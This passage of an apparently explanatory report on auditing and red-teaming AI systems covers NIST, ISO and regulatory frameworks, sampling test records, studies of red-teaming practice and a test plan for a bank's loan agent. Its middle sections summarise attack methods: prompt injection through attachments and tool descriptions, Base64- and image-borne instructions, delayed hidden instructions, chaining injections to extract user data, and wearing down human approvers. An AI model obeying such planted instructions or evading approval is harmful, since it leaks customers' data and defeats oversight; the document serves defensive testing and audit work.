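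This makes Measure 2.7 easy to satisfy on paper. A company that tries ten prompts one afternoon and saves the replies has evaluated and documented something. One auditor might accept this and another reject it without either contradicting NIST. The company and the auditor should agree in writing beforehand on which outcomes apply and what evidence would satisfy each. For the refund assistant, they might require a test from the past six months, run by people who didn't build the assistant, that covers every route by which a stranger's text can reach the model.

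NIST leaves much of the AI RMF unspecified because the same framework has to suit a hospital, a bank and a toy company. That is a fair reason, and a fixed list of attacks from January 2023 would have missed most of what testers now do to agents. But it also means a company can claim to follow the AI RMF without anyone else being able to tell what it did.

### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

The AI RMF has no system of certification or accreditation, so a company that needs a certificate can use ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. This standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. The company can hire an outside certification body to check whether it meets the requirements. Accreditation bodies assess the competence and impartiality of many certifiers.

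Certification usually takes two visits. Auditors first check whether the documents and plans are ready, then look for evidence that staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year in between. The standard requires the company to audit itself, have senior managers review the results and correct any problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must produce a Statement of Applicability that says which it uses and justifies any it leaves out.

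One of these controls requires the company to define and document how it will verify and validate its AI systems. Like the AI RMF, though, the standard doesn't prescribe particular attacks. The certificate applies to the management system and not to any product, so it doesn't certify that the support assistant resists prompt injection. Buyers should also check its scope, because a certificate that covers "development of internal analytics tools" doesn't cover the chatbot the company is selling.

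The choice between ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF depends mostly on who wants the evidence. ISO/IEC 42001 is the better choice for a company selling to a large customer that sends the same questionnaire to 300 suppliers, because that customer will find a certificate convenient. A board that wants to know where its own company is weak can start with the AI RMF, which is free and doesn't require a contract with a certifier. The six records for the refund assistant would be useful evidence in either case.

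### The draft of version 2.0

On 9 December 2026 NIST released a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 for public comment. The illustration in the announcement shows the same four functions, so a company that organises its files by function has no reason yet to rearrange them.

Version 1.0 is still the final text, so an audit that begins this winter should use it and cite the version number. A company can use the draft to prepare for possible changes, but an auditor shouldn't record a failure to meet the draft as non-compliance. Companies whose policies promise to follow "the latest NIST framework" should name a version instead, because that wording may lead to disputes over which document applies.

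### Laws and supervisors that look at test records

A company may choose to ignore the AI RMF, but some laws and regulators give it other reasons to keep test records.

#### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems that are accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose. These systems include many that help decide who gets credit, a job or a school place. Where appropriate, their security measures must address data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality. Article 15 doesn't mention red teaming, but it would be hard to show that a system resists these attacks without trying some of them. The technical documents required by the Act include test logs and test reports, which the people responsible must date and sign.

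The broadband company's support assistant is probably not a high-risk system, but a model the company built to check the credit of new customers in the EU probably would be.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An auditor should check the amended text for the date that applies to a system before reporting its provider as late.

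Since August 2025, Article 55 has explicitly required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing, so testing without keeping records meets only part of the requirement. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations belongs to this group. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that only uses such a model through an API doesn't take on the provider's duty.

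#### Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans a fairly short list of practices, such as developing AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

The Act gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, including "adversarial testing or red-team testing". The defence also covers a company that discovers a violation through an internal review, if it substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's voluntary Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

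To use either defence, a company needs records that show what it found, how and when. A test report dated two weeks after the attorney general's first letter would be unconvincing. Retests are also useful, because a company has 60 days after a notice to cure a violation and must supply documents showing how it did so. Because the Act refers to the "most recent version" of the Profile, a new edition could change what counts as compliance without any vote in Texas. The defence is limited to this Act, so it wouldn't help the broadband company against a customer who sues over a leaked invoice.

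#### US banks

In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework*, a guide for its examiners that is mainly relevant to generative and agentic AI. The guide has 16 components in six groups. One group, Assurance, covers testing, documentation, outside vendors and internal audit. It concerns evidence that controls "continue to operate effectively", which a single test before launch can't provide.

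The OCC suggests classifying a system by what could happen if it fails, how much the bank lets it do alone and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. By this reasoning, the refund assistant needs more thorough testing than it did when it only answered questions, even if the company hasn't changed the model.

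Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the records a bank might keep. Before launch and after any material change, the bank could document what the system is for, who may use it, which data it can reach and which actions it can take. Monitoring could cover rare events that might cause serious harm as well as average performance. An average would hide an event like the invoice assistant's one leak in 50 ordinary questions.

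None of this binds banks. The OCC doesn't expect them to assess themselves against the framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). But a bank would be unwise to ignore the questions its examiner may ask. American Banker's *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece published before the framework, notes that the Government Accountability Office judged earlier model guidance to be a rule despite its label. The piece also predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors generative and agentic AI. A bank can answer that with real test records, but may have more trouble if it has only filled in a form with 16 headings.

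#### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised outside audits under a September 2026 accord with the White House. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the companies agreed to in December. Each will form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and set minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The promise of board review is weaker, as the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House saying that each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the end of January.

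These dates are awkward because the auditors may start work a month before the internal standards exist. Each company will also write its own standards, and a company that sets easy ones could get a clean report for meeting them. The auditors could reduce this problem by publishing the standards with their conclusions, which would at least let outsiders compare the six companies.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who may carry out the assessments or what independence requires. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or accept a scope so narrow that customers mistake a limited result for approval of the whole system. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule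 that favoured accredited firms. The criticism is still right, because either failure would also ruin an audit by Schellman.

Desai also points to a joint offering from AICPA, the accountants' body, and AIUC, the organisation behind the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents. It combines SOC 2, a well-established report on a company's controls, with technical tests of agents that assessors repeat every quarter. This suits AI audits better than an annual document review, since an agent can change several times between reviews.

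### Complete files and insecure systems

A company can have every record an auditor asks for and still run an insecure system. Suppose the refund assistant has been live for six months, and all six records are on file and genuine. Each refund still waits for an employee's approval, but the employees now approve 200 a day and, according to the payment log, typically spend three seconds on each. That is too little time to read the ticket or notice that an attachment has changed the account number, so the approval step no longer works as a control.

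Updates can cause the same problem. If the supplier replaces the commercial model with a newer version, the company's procedure may treat the change as routine maintenance that needs no retest. The test report would then describe a model that no customer uses, but an auditor who compared the report only with the procedure would find no fault.

Conversely, a small company with excellent engineers may run a very secure system and write almost nothing down. An auditor still has to report the missing evidence, because without records an outsider can't distinguish the company from one that never tested anything.

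Records make insecure systems easier to find. Nobody could have discovered the three-second approvals without the payment log, or known that the test report was out of date without its version number. Critics of compliance work conclude from cases like these that audits produce paperwork instead of security, which is a fair criticism of audits that only review the records. Auditors should use the records to decide what to check for themselves.

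### Sampling records and repeating tests

US standards for auditing public companies rank the ways of testing a control by the evidence they usually produce. From weakest to strongest, these are asking people about the control, watching them perform it, inspecting the documents, and performing the control again. An AI auditor can't repeat everything, so the first step is to choose a sample.

The auditor should choose it, not the company, and should draw it from a list that the company didn't prepare for the audit. Suppose the company's ticket system shows 60 security findings that staff closed during the year. If $d$ of the $N$ findings had no retest and the auditor picks $n$ of them at random, the chance of missing all the bad ones is

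$$\frac{\binom{N-d}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

With 6 bad cases among the 60, a sample of 15 has a 16% chance of missing them all. A sample of 25 reduces this to about 3%. The ten extra tickets might take an afternoon, but they are worth checking. The auditor should also add a few findings by hand, such as any that involve money or customers' records, because a random sample could easily contain only typing errors in help pages. These hand-picked cases shouldn't count towards the calculation, which assumes a random sample.

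The auditor then repeats some of the tests on a copy of the live system, with the client's permission. The invoice leak is a good first test because the retriever gives the same result each time. The auditor repeats the original search with new fictitious customers and a new marked invoice. If the invoice appears even once, the fix has failed.

Tests of the model itself need more care. The refund assistant's retest found 13 fraudulent requests in 300 attempts, or about 4%. Suppose the auditor repeats the test with 100 attempts and gets 9. The difference is about 5 percentage points, but its 95% margin of error is about 6, even if the attempts are independent, so the auditor has no good reason to accuse anyone of misreporting. If the result were 20 in 100, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the auditor should ask what had changed since the retest.

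The auditor should also commission new attacks from testers who haven't seen the originals. If the originals almost never work and the new ones often do, the company has probably blocked the original attacks without fixing the underlying weakness.

The employees' approvals need a separate test. With senior management's agreement, the auditor could add 20 obviously fraudulent refund requests to the queue, with their payment blocked at a later step, and count how many the employees approve. Managers should agree beforehand not to punish individuals for the result. If employees approve 14 of the 20, the fault lies mainly with a process that gives each of them hundreds of requests a day.

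Many auditors don't know how to write prompt injections, but they can hire testers who do, as long as those testers didn't build the system or run the original test. The auditor still has to choose which tests to repeat and interpret the results.

If one of these repeated tests retrieves another customer's invoice, the report should contain two findings. The first is the leak, and the second is that the company closed the original finding without noticing that the leak was still there. The second may be more serious, because staff closed the other 59 findings through the same process.

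## Studies of how well the frameworks work

None of the studies below gave comparable teams different frameworks and counted what each team found, so they don't establish whether a different framework would catch the broadband company's invoice leak sooner. Some reviewed the text of the frameworks. Microsoft's red team reported on its own work, academics criticised red teaming in general, and a NIST scientist published a mathematical proof about the limits of guardrails.

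### Audits of the documents

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI RMF leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed. This does not mean that the AI RMF covers less than a third of AI risks.

Between May 2023 and May 2024, five researchers read three documents line by line: NIST's Playbook of suggested actions for the AI RMF, a data protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, an EU self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. The researchers logged a "security concern" wherever a recommendation, if followed as written, could weaken security. They rated the probability of each concern from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4. Four industry experts then each spent about an hour checking a sample of the concerns.

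The 69.23% is the share of the researchers' 78 concerns about the Playbook that they rated as high or extremely high risk. They call these concerns "unaddressed" in their formula, but the concerns are faults they found in the document, and they had no independent list of AI risks to compare it with. By this measure, a document whose only fault was serious would score 100%, and the Playbook's score would get worse if NIST corrected only the minor faults.

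The paper's own counts also give a different percentage:

| Document | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share from these counts | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF Playbook | 78 | 49 | 62.8% | 69.23% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 75% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63.3% | 80% |

The three documents are almost equal on these counts, so the counts don't support the published ranking. The counts come from the first version of the paper, but Madhavan and colleagues kept the published percentages when they revised it in July 2025.

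The scores would depend on judgement even if the arithmetic were consistent. The researchers agreed closely about which passages raised a concern (0.88 for the NIST document, where 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that they applied their definition consistently, but not that vague phrases in a framework lead to break-ins. The incidents they cite as illustrations include a 2015 breach at the health insurer Anthem and a 2017 leak at Cloudflare, both years before the AI RMF existed. Security metrics had similar problems before they were applied to AI. *A Novel Model for Vulnerability Analysis through Enhanced Directed Graphs* (2021) cites earlier findings that hardly any security metric has solid theory or evidence behind it.

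Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and say they aren't accusing the frameworks of failing at their original purposes. They criticise organisations that treat a governance document as a security guide, and they are right to do so. Their list of concerns is useful to an auditor who ignores the percentages. For example, 32 of the 78 concerns involve processes that NIST left undefined, such as how to retire a supplier's model. A company can define these processes itself before the audit starts.

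The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, reviewed a wider set of frameworks without scoring them. CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025) finds that NIST's framework provides the strongest foundation for managing AI risk systematically, but that organisations following it struggle to reduce the risks they identify. It praises OWASP's Top 10 for LLMs because teams can act on it immediately, but faults it for covering only language models. It finds that ATLAS covers attacks well but is weak on defences.

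The contributors include security staff from Google, Amazon, Cisco and IBM, and most of these judgements are plausible. But CoSAI does not report testing any framework, and it gets at least one fact wrong. It says ATLAS documents more than 80 techniques "observed in production environments", but ATLAS also includes techniques that have worked only in research or demonstrations.

CoSAI also wanted frameworks to converge instead of multiplying. A Cisco employee co-led that work, and five months later Cisco published its own framework. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) analyses gaps in existing frameworks and offers a unified one to fill them.

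A document review can show that a framework omits a subject or explains it badly, but not that testers who use the framework will miss that subject, because experienced testers may cover it anyway.

### Microsoft's reports from practice

Reports from working red teams at least describe the results of testing real products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team had carried out by October 2024. The products tested are now old, and few of them resembled today's agents, so the paper is best read as a historical record.

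Microsoft's experience suggests that ATLAS is useful for describing attacks but insufficient for planning them. The team labelled its attacks with ATLAS and ATT&CK techniques whenever it could, but it didn't plan from those catalogues. It started with the harm that would matter most in a given product and worked backwards to ways of causing it. It also wrote its own scheme for describing attacks, in which the "actor" may be an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. ATLAS doesn't cover such users because it catalogues adversaries.

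The operations also give some reasons to doubt a fixed checklist. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a large model may obey malicious instructions written in Base64, while a small one can't read them, so testing the small model for this would probably waste time. They also found that simple attacks often worked as well as mathematically optimised ones, and sometimes better. One model usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on an image.

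In another operation, the testers used prompts in a less common language to discover a product's internal functions. They then used an indirect prompt injection to generate a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Someone who tested each weakness separately might have rated them all minor.

The paper doesn't report how many operations found a serious weakness or how long they took. Microsoft also didn't run comparable operations without ATLAS, so nobody can tell whether the catalogue helped its testers find anything.

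Microsoft later came closer to testing a framework, this time one of its own. In April 2025 it published a taxonomy of the ways agents fail. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the work began with failures that its red team had found in the company's own agents. Much of the taxonomy was still prediction, based on interviews and threat modelling. The red team then spent 12 months testing deployed agents. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that the results confirmed some predictions, falsified others and revealed failures that nobody had anticipated. Version 2.0 adds seven categories:

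| New category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plugin, tool or prompt template contains plain-language instructions that change the agent's behaviour |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to the attacker's goal |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the coordinating agent doesn't check |
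| Visual attacks on computer-use agents | Something on the screen that looks harmless to a person carries instructions for the agent |
| Session context contamination | Material planted early in a long session biases later steps |
| MCP and plugin abuse | A malicious tool server hides instructions in a tool's description or overrides a trusted server |
| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules for when it asks for approval |

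Not all seven additions reflect a failed prediction by Microsoft. Goal hijacking, for example, refines an existing entry on compromised agents, and MCP became a common standard only after the first version. But a team that treated the 2025 taxonomy as complete would have had no entry for attacks on agents that read a screen.

Capability disclosure is the new category with the clearest lesson for pentesters. In many of the most damaging attacks, Microsoft's testers first got the agent to reveal how it worked, often just by asking. A leaked system prompt can therefore deserve a higher severity rating in an agent than in a chatbot, where it would be a minor finding.

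Testers bypassed human approval more consistently than any other control, and the first version had already listed it as a weak point. They wore people down with requests or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. In several engagements, an outside input led to serious results, such as stolen data, with no human action after the agent was started. Microsoft warns that tests of the model alone won't reveal chains like these.

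Microsoft's findings are good evidence that the weaknesses exist in deployed agents and are worth testing for, but much weaker evidence of how well the taxonomy works. Microsoft says testers bypassed human approval at "very high frequency" but gives no rate or number of engagements, and its announcement doesn't list the predictions that proved false. The same testers might have found the same problems using OWASP's agentic list or no list.

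### The "security theater" argument

Some academics question whether red teaming deserves the confidence that companies and governments place in it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examines six exercises that companies or event organisers had made public, including the event at DEF CON and tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. It also reviews the research literature and public comments sent to NIST.

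A study of six cases found little agreement about what red teaming should cover, who should do it or what to report. Many exercises had a goal as broad as finding "harmful" behaviour. The organisers hoped this would produce a variety of attacks, but some testers with limited time kept returning to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce, so more difficult risks may have gone untested. The public could see specific examples of what the testers had found in only three of the six cases.

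Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red teaming as an answer to every AI risk verges on "security theater", or measures that reassure people without making them much safer. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) observes that red teaming eases the fears of the public, governments and investors, and that companies often advertise new products as red-teamed.

Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote their paper partly in response to scepticism about red teaming, and their cases show that testers find real weaknesses. They also argue that people can explore new kinds of harm that no benchmark measures yet. In one operation, they connected a jailbroken model to speech software as a proof of concept for an automated scammer that talks with its victims.

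Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, but object that outsiders can't tell whether they do. Microsoft's paper only partly answers this objection. It shows that red teaming finds risks, but Microsoft's red team leaves the fixes to the product teams, so a list of its discoveries doesn't show how much harm the company prevented.

Feffer and colleagues also offer a bank of questions for anyone planning an exercise. They ask, for example, whether the testers' resources match those of a real attacker, what level of risk is acceptable, and who is responsible for fixing the problems found. A buyer could put most of these questions into a contract. But the question bank is itself an untested framework, and they list evaluating it as future work.

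Majumdar and colleagues complain instead that AI red teams concentrate on the model and neglect the people, software and decisions around it. They want red teaming to cover seven stages, from a system's inception to its retirement. The team would ask at inception whether the problem needs AI at all, and during design how users might rely on the system too much.

Microsoft's later experience with agents supports their case for testing whole systems. Their wider proposal is less convincing because a company already has other ways to question a project's purpose, such as the Map function of the AI RMF, and calling that work red teaming would make the term even vaguer. Adding it to red teaming could also leave less of a fixed budget for attacks. With the refund assistant, someone should have asked early on whether employees could review 200 refunds a day, but that person didn't need to be a red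 teamer.

### NIST's proof about guardrails

In June 2026, NIST announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". NIST said the result supports continuous monitoring and updating rather than testing a system once and declaring it secure.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. In Vassilev's version, a policy determines which prompts a system must block, and a "checker" stands for all the guardrails that enforce that policy. The checker accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify.

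The main theorem assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of any length. There are then infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding a harmless sentence about the weather. The proof has five steps:

1. Choose a large number $n$ and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
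3. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. It stops when the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt, and it outputs that prompt.
4. This program has a length of about $c + \log_2 n$ bits, where $c$ is fixed. If $c$ is 10,000 and $n$ is a million, the program has about 10,020 bits, far fewer than $n$.
5. If the program ever stopped, it would output a prompt that no program so short can output. It therefore never stops, which means that the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt.

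The checker therefore misses infinitely many truths about forbidden prompts. But these truths are about the length of computer programs, and a filter can block a prompt without using any of them. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the five steps. Suppose a bank's chatbot accepts only 50 approved, harmless questions. Its rules are finite, but no adversarial prompt will evade them.

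Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt, but the proof as written doesn't cover a system whose guardrails are much larger than the longest prompt. A program can output any prompt by containing it, so the statement in step 1 can be true only if $n$ is no larger than roughly the length of the longest prompt. The search program has to be shorter than $n$, and it contains the guardrails' code. A prompt of a million tokens is about 32 million bits, while a filter that is itself a language model with a billion parameters takes up billions of bits.

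NIST's practical claim is still very likely true for a chatbot that has to answer almost anything, and the better evidence for it is experience. Vassilev lists many ways to disguise a request, including poetry, role play, elaborate politeness and pictures drawn with keyboard characters. In the Gray Swan competitions, attackers succeeded against every model.

Other theorists have reached similar conclusions. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that nobody can verify a general AI system once and for all, and that the problem returns when the system modifies itself. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title, though engineers may still be able to verify particular programs. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed impossibility theorems in *Impossibility Results in AI* and concluded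 that they rule out 100% guarantees of security. They also found that some of the theorems are too specific or depend on unstated assumptions that limit their use.

How long a one-off test remains useful therefore depends on what it tested. A test of the access check in the broadband company's retriever, combined with a code review, remains good evidence until somebody changes the code or the data it relies on. A test of whether the refund assistant follows hidden instructions loses value faster, because attackers can invent new wording even if the company changes nothing.

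NIST recommends red teaming constantly, updating guardrails continuously, and preparing to limit damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. The advice is sensible, but the proof doesn't show how often to test or which framework to use.

### A head-to-head trial

An experiment could show which framework helps testers most. It shouldn't compare all six at once, because a platform control catalogue and OpenAI's account of recruiting experts serve different purposes. Application pentests would be a good first case, since a team could reasonably use either OWASP's Manual or ATLAS for them.

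| Element | Design |
|---|---|
| Teams | Pairs of testers, some experienced with AI applications and some new to them |
| Groups | OWASP's Manual, ATLAS, or the team's usual method, with random assignment |
| Target | Identical copies of one application with 20 planted weaknesses |
| Conditions | Five days, grey-box access and the same tools for everyone |
| Main result | The number of planted weaknesses for which a team supplies a repeatable exploit |
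| Other results | Unplanned weaknesses, false findings and hours spent |
| Judges | Engineers who read the reports with all framework codes and headings removed |

The choice of planted weaknesses could decide the winner. If the organisers took all 20 from OWASP's lists, the teams with OWASP's Manual would have an unfair advantage. An independent panel should choose the weaknesses from real incidents, include ordinary web flaws and some weaknesses that neither document describes, and finalise the list before recruiting any teams. The panel would also have to publish its own standard for a serious weakness, because the field hasn't agreed on one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists "what constitutes adequate protection" among the questions that security standards still have to address.

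Without the usual-method group, the trial could show that one framework beats the other, but not that either is better than letting skilled people work as they normally do. Experienced testers will already know some of OWASP's material, so a framework may appear to help them less than it once did. The results for newcomers would show what the documents add for people who don't already know the material.

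The number of teams depends on how much they vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ weaknesses between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

teams, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between teams. Suppose teams typically find 8 of the 20 weaknesses, with a standard deviation of 3, and the organisers want to detect an improvement of 2. Each group then needs about 36 teams, or 108 in all. At two testers for five days each, that is 1,080 days of work.

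The organisers could recruit fewer teams by first having each one test a different application in its usual way, then using that score to adjust the final results for skill. If the two scores correlated at 0.7, about 18 teams per group would be enough. Each team would work twice as long, so the total number of days would stay the same, but 54 teams would be much easier to find than 108.

Finding more weaknesses helps prevent harm only if engineers can fix them. The organisers could give each report to a separate group of engineers, allow a week for repairs, and then have new attackers test the repaired application. This would reward clear reports as well as clever attacks. A team that found 12 weaknesses but explained them badly might leave the application less secure than a team that found eight and explained them well.

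Counting real incidents would be a more direct measure but far harder. If 5% of companies had a serious AI incident each year and a framework halved that rate, a trial would need about 900 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also depend on companies noticing their incidents and reporting them honestly.

A large red team, such as Microsoft's, could run a smaller trial during its normal work. It could randomly assign a framework to each new operation and record the findings, hours spent and fixes. Because it would be testing different products rather than identical copies of one application, the team could detect only a large difference between frameworks.

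## Combining the frameworks in one engagement

No trial has shown which framework finds the most weaknesses, so a client has to choose based on what it needs to learn. The choice is harder when one system combines an application, a commercial model, a shared platform and a regulated business. Suppose a US national bank has built an agent to process personal loan applications. The bank and its results are fictitious. The agent reads the payslips and bank statements that applicants upload, looks up customer records, drafts a recommendation for a loan officer, and emails applicants when a document is missing. The bank reaches a commercial model through an API. It runs the agent on a data platform that its fraud and marketing teams also use, and OCC examiners can ask how it tested the agent.

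### Five questions in order

A bank that starts by picking a framework may discover too late that nobody can use the results. It should instead answer five questions about each part of the system, in this order:

1. What can the client change? The bank can rewrite the agent's instructions, remove a tool or tighten a permission. It can't retrain the model, so a long list of the model's flaws would give its engineers little to do.
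2. Who will act on the report? This should be a named person with the authority and budget to fix things. If there isn't one, the bank should appoint someone before it pays for testing.
3. What access will the testers get? With only an applicant's account, they might get data out of the agent but couldn't show which permission allowed it.
4. What evidence will the reader accept? An engineer wants an attack to repeat. A chief risk officer wants to know what the attack could cost and who decided to live with the risk. If the agreed access can't produce that evidence, the bank has to widen the access or drop the work.
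5. Which framework leads? By this point there is usually only one sensible answer.

| | Agent | Bought model | Shared platform | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the bank can change | Instructions, tools, permissions, approval steps | Version, settings, contract | Accounts, network rules, logs | Policies and who decides |
| Who acts | Lending software team | Vendor manager | Platform team | Chief risk officer |
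| Access | Grey-box, on a copy | API and the provider's documents | A read-only administrator account and an ordinary one | Records and interviews |
| Evidence | Repeatable exploits | The provider's test reports and written answers | Settings, and attacks on the main controls | Dated records with named decisions |
| Leading framework | OWASP's guides | None | DASF | AI RMF |

The bank doesn't need a lead framework for the model because it is reviewing someone else's tests. The method in OpenAI's account of its red teaming applies to language models like the one in the agent, but it helps a provider decide how to change a model before release. If the bank used it, it would be paying experts to find problems that only its supplier can fix.

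### When to add a second framework

A second framework is worth adding only if it changes a test, a fix or a record. Otherwise it only adds a column of codes to the report.

ATLAS passes because it adds a test. Some agents can't use certain tools while they are handling a message that contains untrusted text. An attacker can get around this restriction by writing an instruction that takes effect later, which MITRE catalogues as Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (AML.T0094). A loan application goes through several stages over several days, so the bank's testers add a document with a hidden instruction that takes effect when the loan officer asks the agent for a summary.

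The bank needs the NIST taxonomy for only one test, which measures how often hidden instructions work. NIST's terms for an attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities help the testers set the conditions for that test. The other findings don't need NIST codes, because nobody at the bank sorts findings by them. The report should include ATLAS numbers, because the bank's security analysts use them to track attacks.

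The same rule works for documents outside the six, such as the OCC's guide for examiners, which passes because it suggests a test that the bank had not planned. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may document and test how it would detect, contain and suspend a failing system and carry on without it. The testers ask staff to switch the agent off during a working day and process applications by hand. The exercise takes half a day and would reveal an important gap if nobody knows who is allowed to switch the agent off.

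### Ofcom's estimate of the effort

Buyers have few published figures to budget from. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper by the UK's communications regulator, found that no firm publicly disclosed the full cost of a red-team exercise. Ofcom therefore estimated the staff time for a hypothetical exercise, in which a large social media service used mostly by children plans to add a chatbot that produces text and images. The service tests whether the chatbot will generate content that promotes eating disorders. Its team writes prompts by hand, expands them to 10,000 with a language model, and uses classifiers to grade the replies.

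| Stage | Person-days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling the team, setting objectives and writing scenarios | 43 | 30% |
| Running the attacks | 55 | 38% |
| Analysing the results | 30 | 21% |
| Writing the report | 15 | 10% |
| Total | 143 | |

These estimates are for a service's first red-teaming exercise, which tests one chatbot for a single kind of harm. Ofcom expects later exercises to cost less. Its estimates leave out computing costs, which it considers minor for most services, and the cost of fixing the problems the team finds, which could be the largest item.

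The split between stages is probably more useful than the total. Attacks take up well under half the time, so at the same proportions a 20-day pentest would include fewer than eight days of attacks. A vendor who promises 20 days of attacks has either left out the analysis or will charge for it separately.

Ten technologists working for a week account for 50 of the 55 days for running the attacks. A script can send the 10,000 prompts, so fewer technologists might be enough. Even if one did the work of all ten, the exercise would take 98 days, because the planning, analysis and writing would take as long as before.

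Most of the real exercises that Ofcom lists were at large model providers. About 50 experts tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, each for 10 to 40 hours, reportedly at around $100 an hour. That is 63 to 250 eight-hour days and $50,000 to $200,000 in fees, excluding OpenAI's own staff. Meta used 350 people on Llama 2. Google's exercises typically lasted six weeks to three months. A bank testing one agent should not use any of these figures as its target, but they suggest that a five-day "full AI red team" will not be thorough.

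### Work packages for the loan agent

The bank's budget is 65 days of testers' and reviewers' time:

| Work package | Framework | Days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope, rules and fictitious applicants | None | 5 | A signed plan and safe test data |
| Platform inspection and attacks | DASF | 12 | Weak settings, and controls that failed under attack |
| Attacks on the agent | OWASP, with ATLAS | 20 | Repeatable exploits |
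| Measured test of hidden instructions | NIST taxonomy | 6 | A success rate for each attack text |
| Review of the provider's evidence | None | 3 | A list of answered and unanswered questions |
| Review of the bank's records | AI RMF | 5 | Gaps in approvals, decisions and fixes |
| Report | All that passed the rule | 5 | One list of findings, each with an owner |
| Retest | Same as the original test | 9 | Proof that the fixes work, or that they don't |

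The figures are illustrative. The total is less than half of Ofcom's, partly because a script searches for marked records that the testers plant, while Ofcom's team has to judge whether thousands of replies are harmful. One of Ofcom's interviewees said red teamers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing content. A plan that depends on two people reading transcripts for three weeks will therefore miss things towards the end.

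The platform inspection comes before the attacks on the agent because the agent's account permissions show what it could leak. One person should lead both packages. If different vendors do the work and never talk, the platform vendor may rate the account's broad permissions a medium risk and the application vendor may give the same rating to an agent that follows instructions from untrusted sources, when the two together may be a critical risk.

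The firm that ran the tests should not review the bank's records, since it would be assessing its own work. The bank's internal auditors could do this review if they had no part in building the agent.

If the bank has only 40 days, it should narrow the scope. It could skip the measured test and inspect only the platform accounts that the agent uses. It should keep the retest, because without it the bank would have a list of problems and no evidence that it had solved them. The retest will be tempting to cut because it comes last, close to the launch date. Experts told Ofcom that some firms skip the fixes entirely in their eagerness to launch.

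### Risks that stay outside the tests

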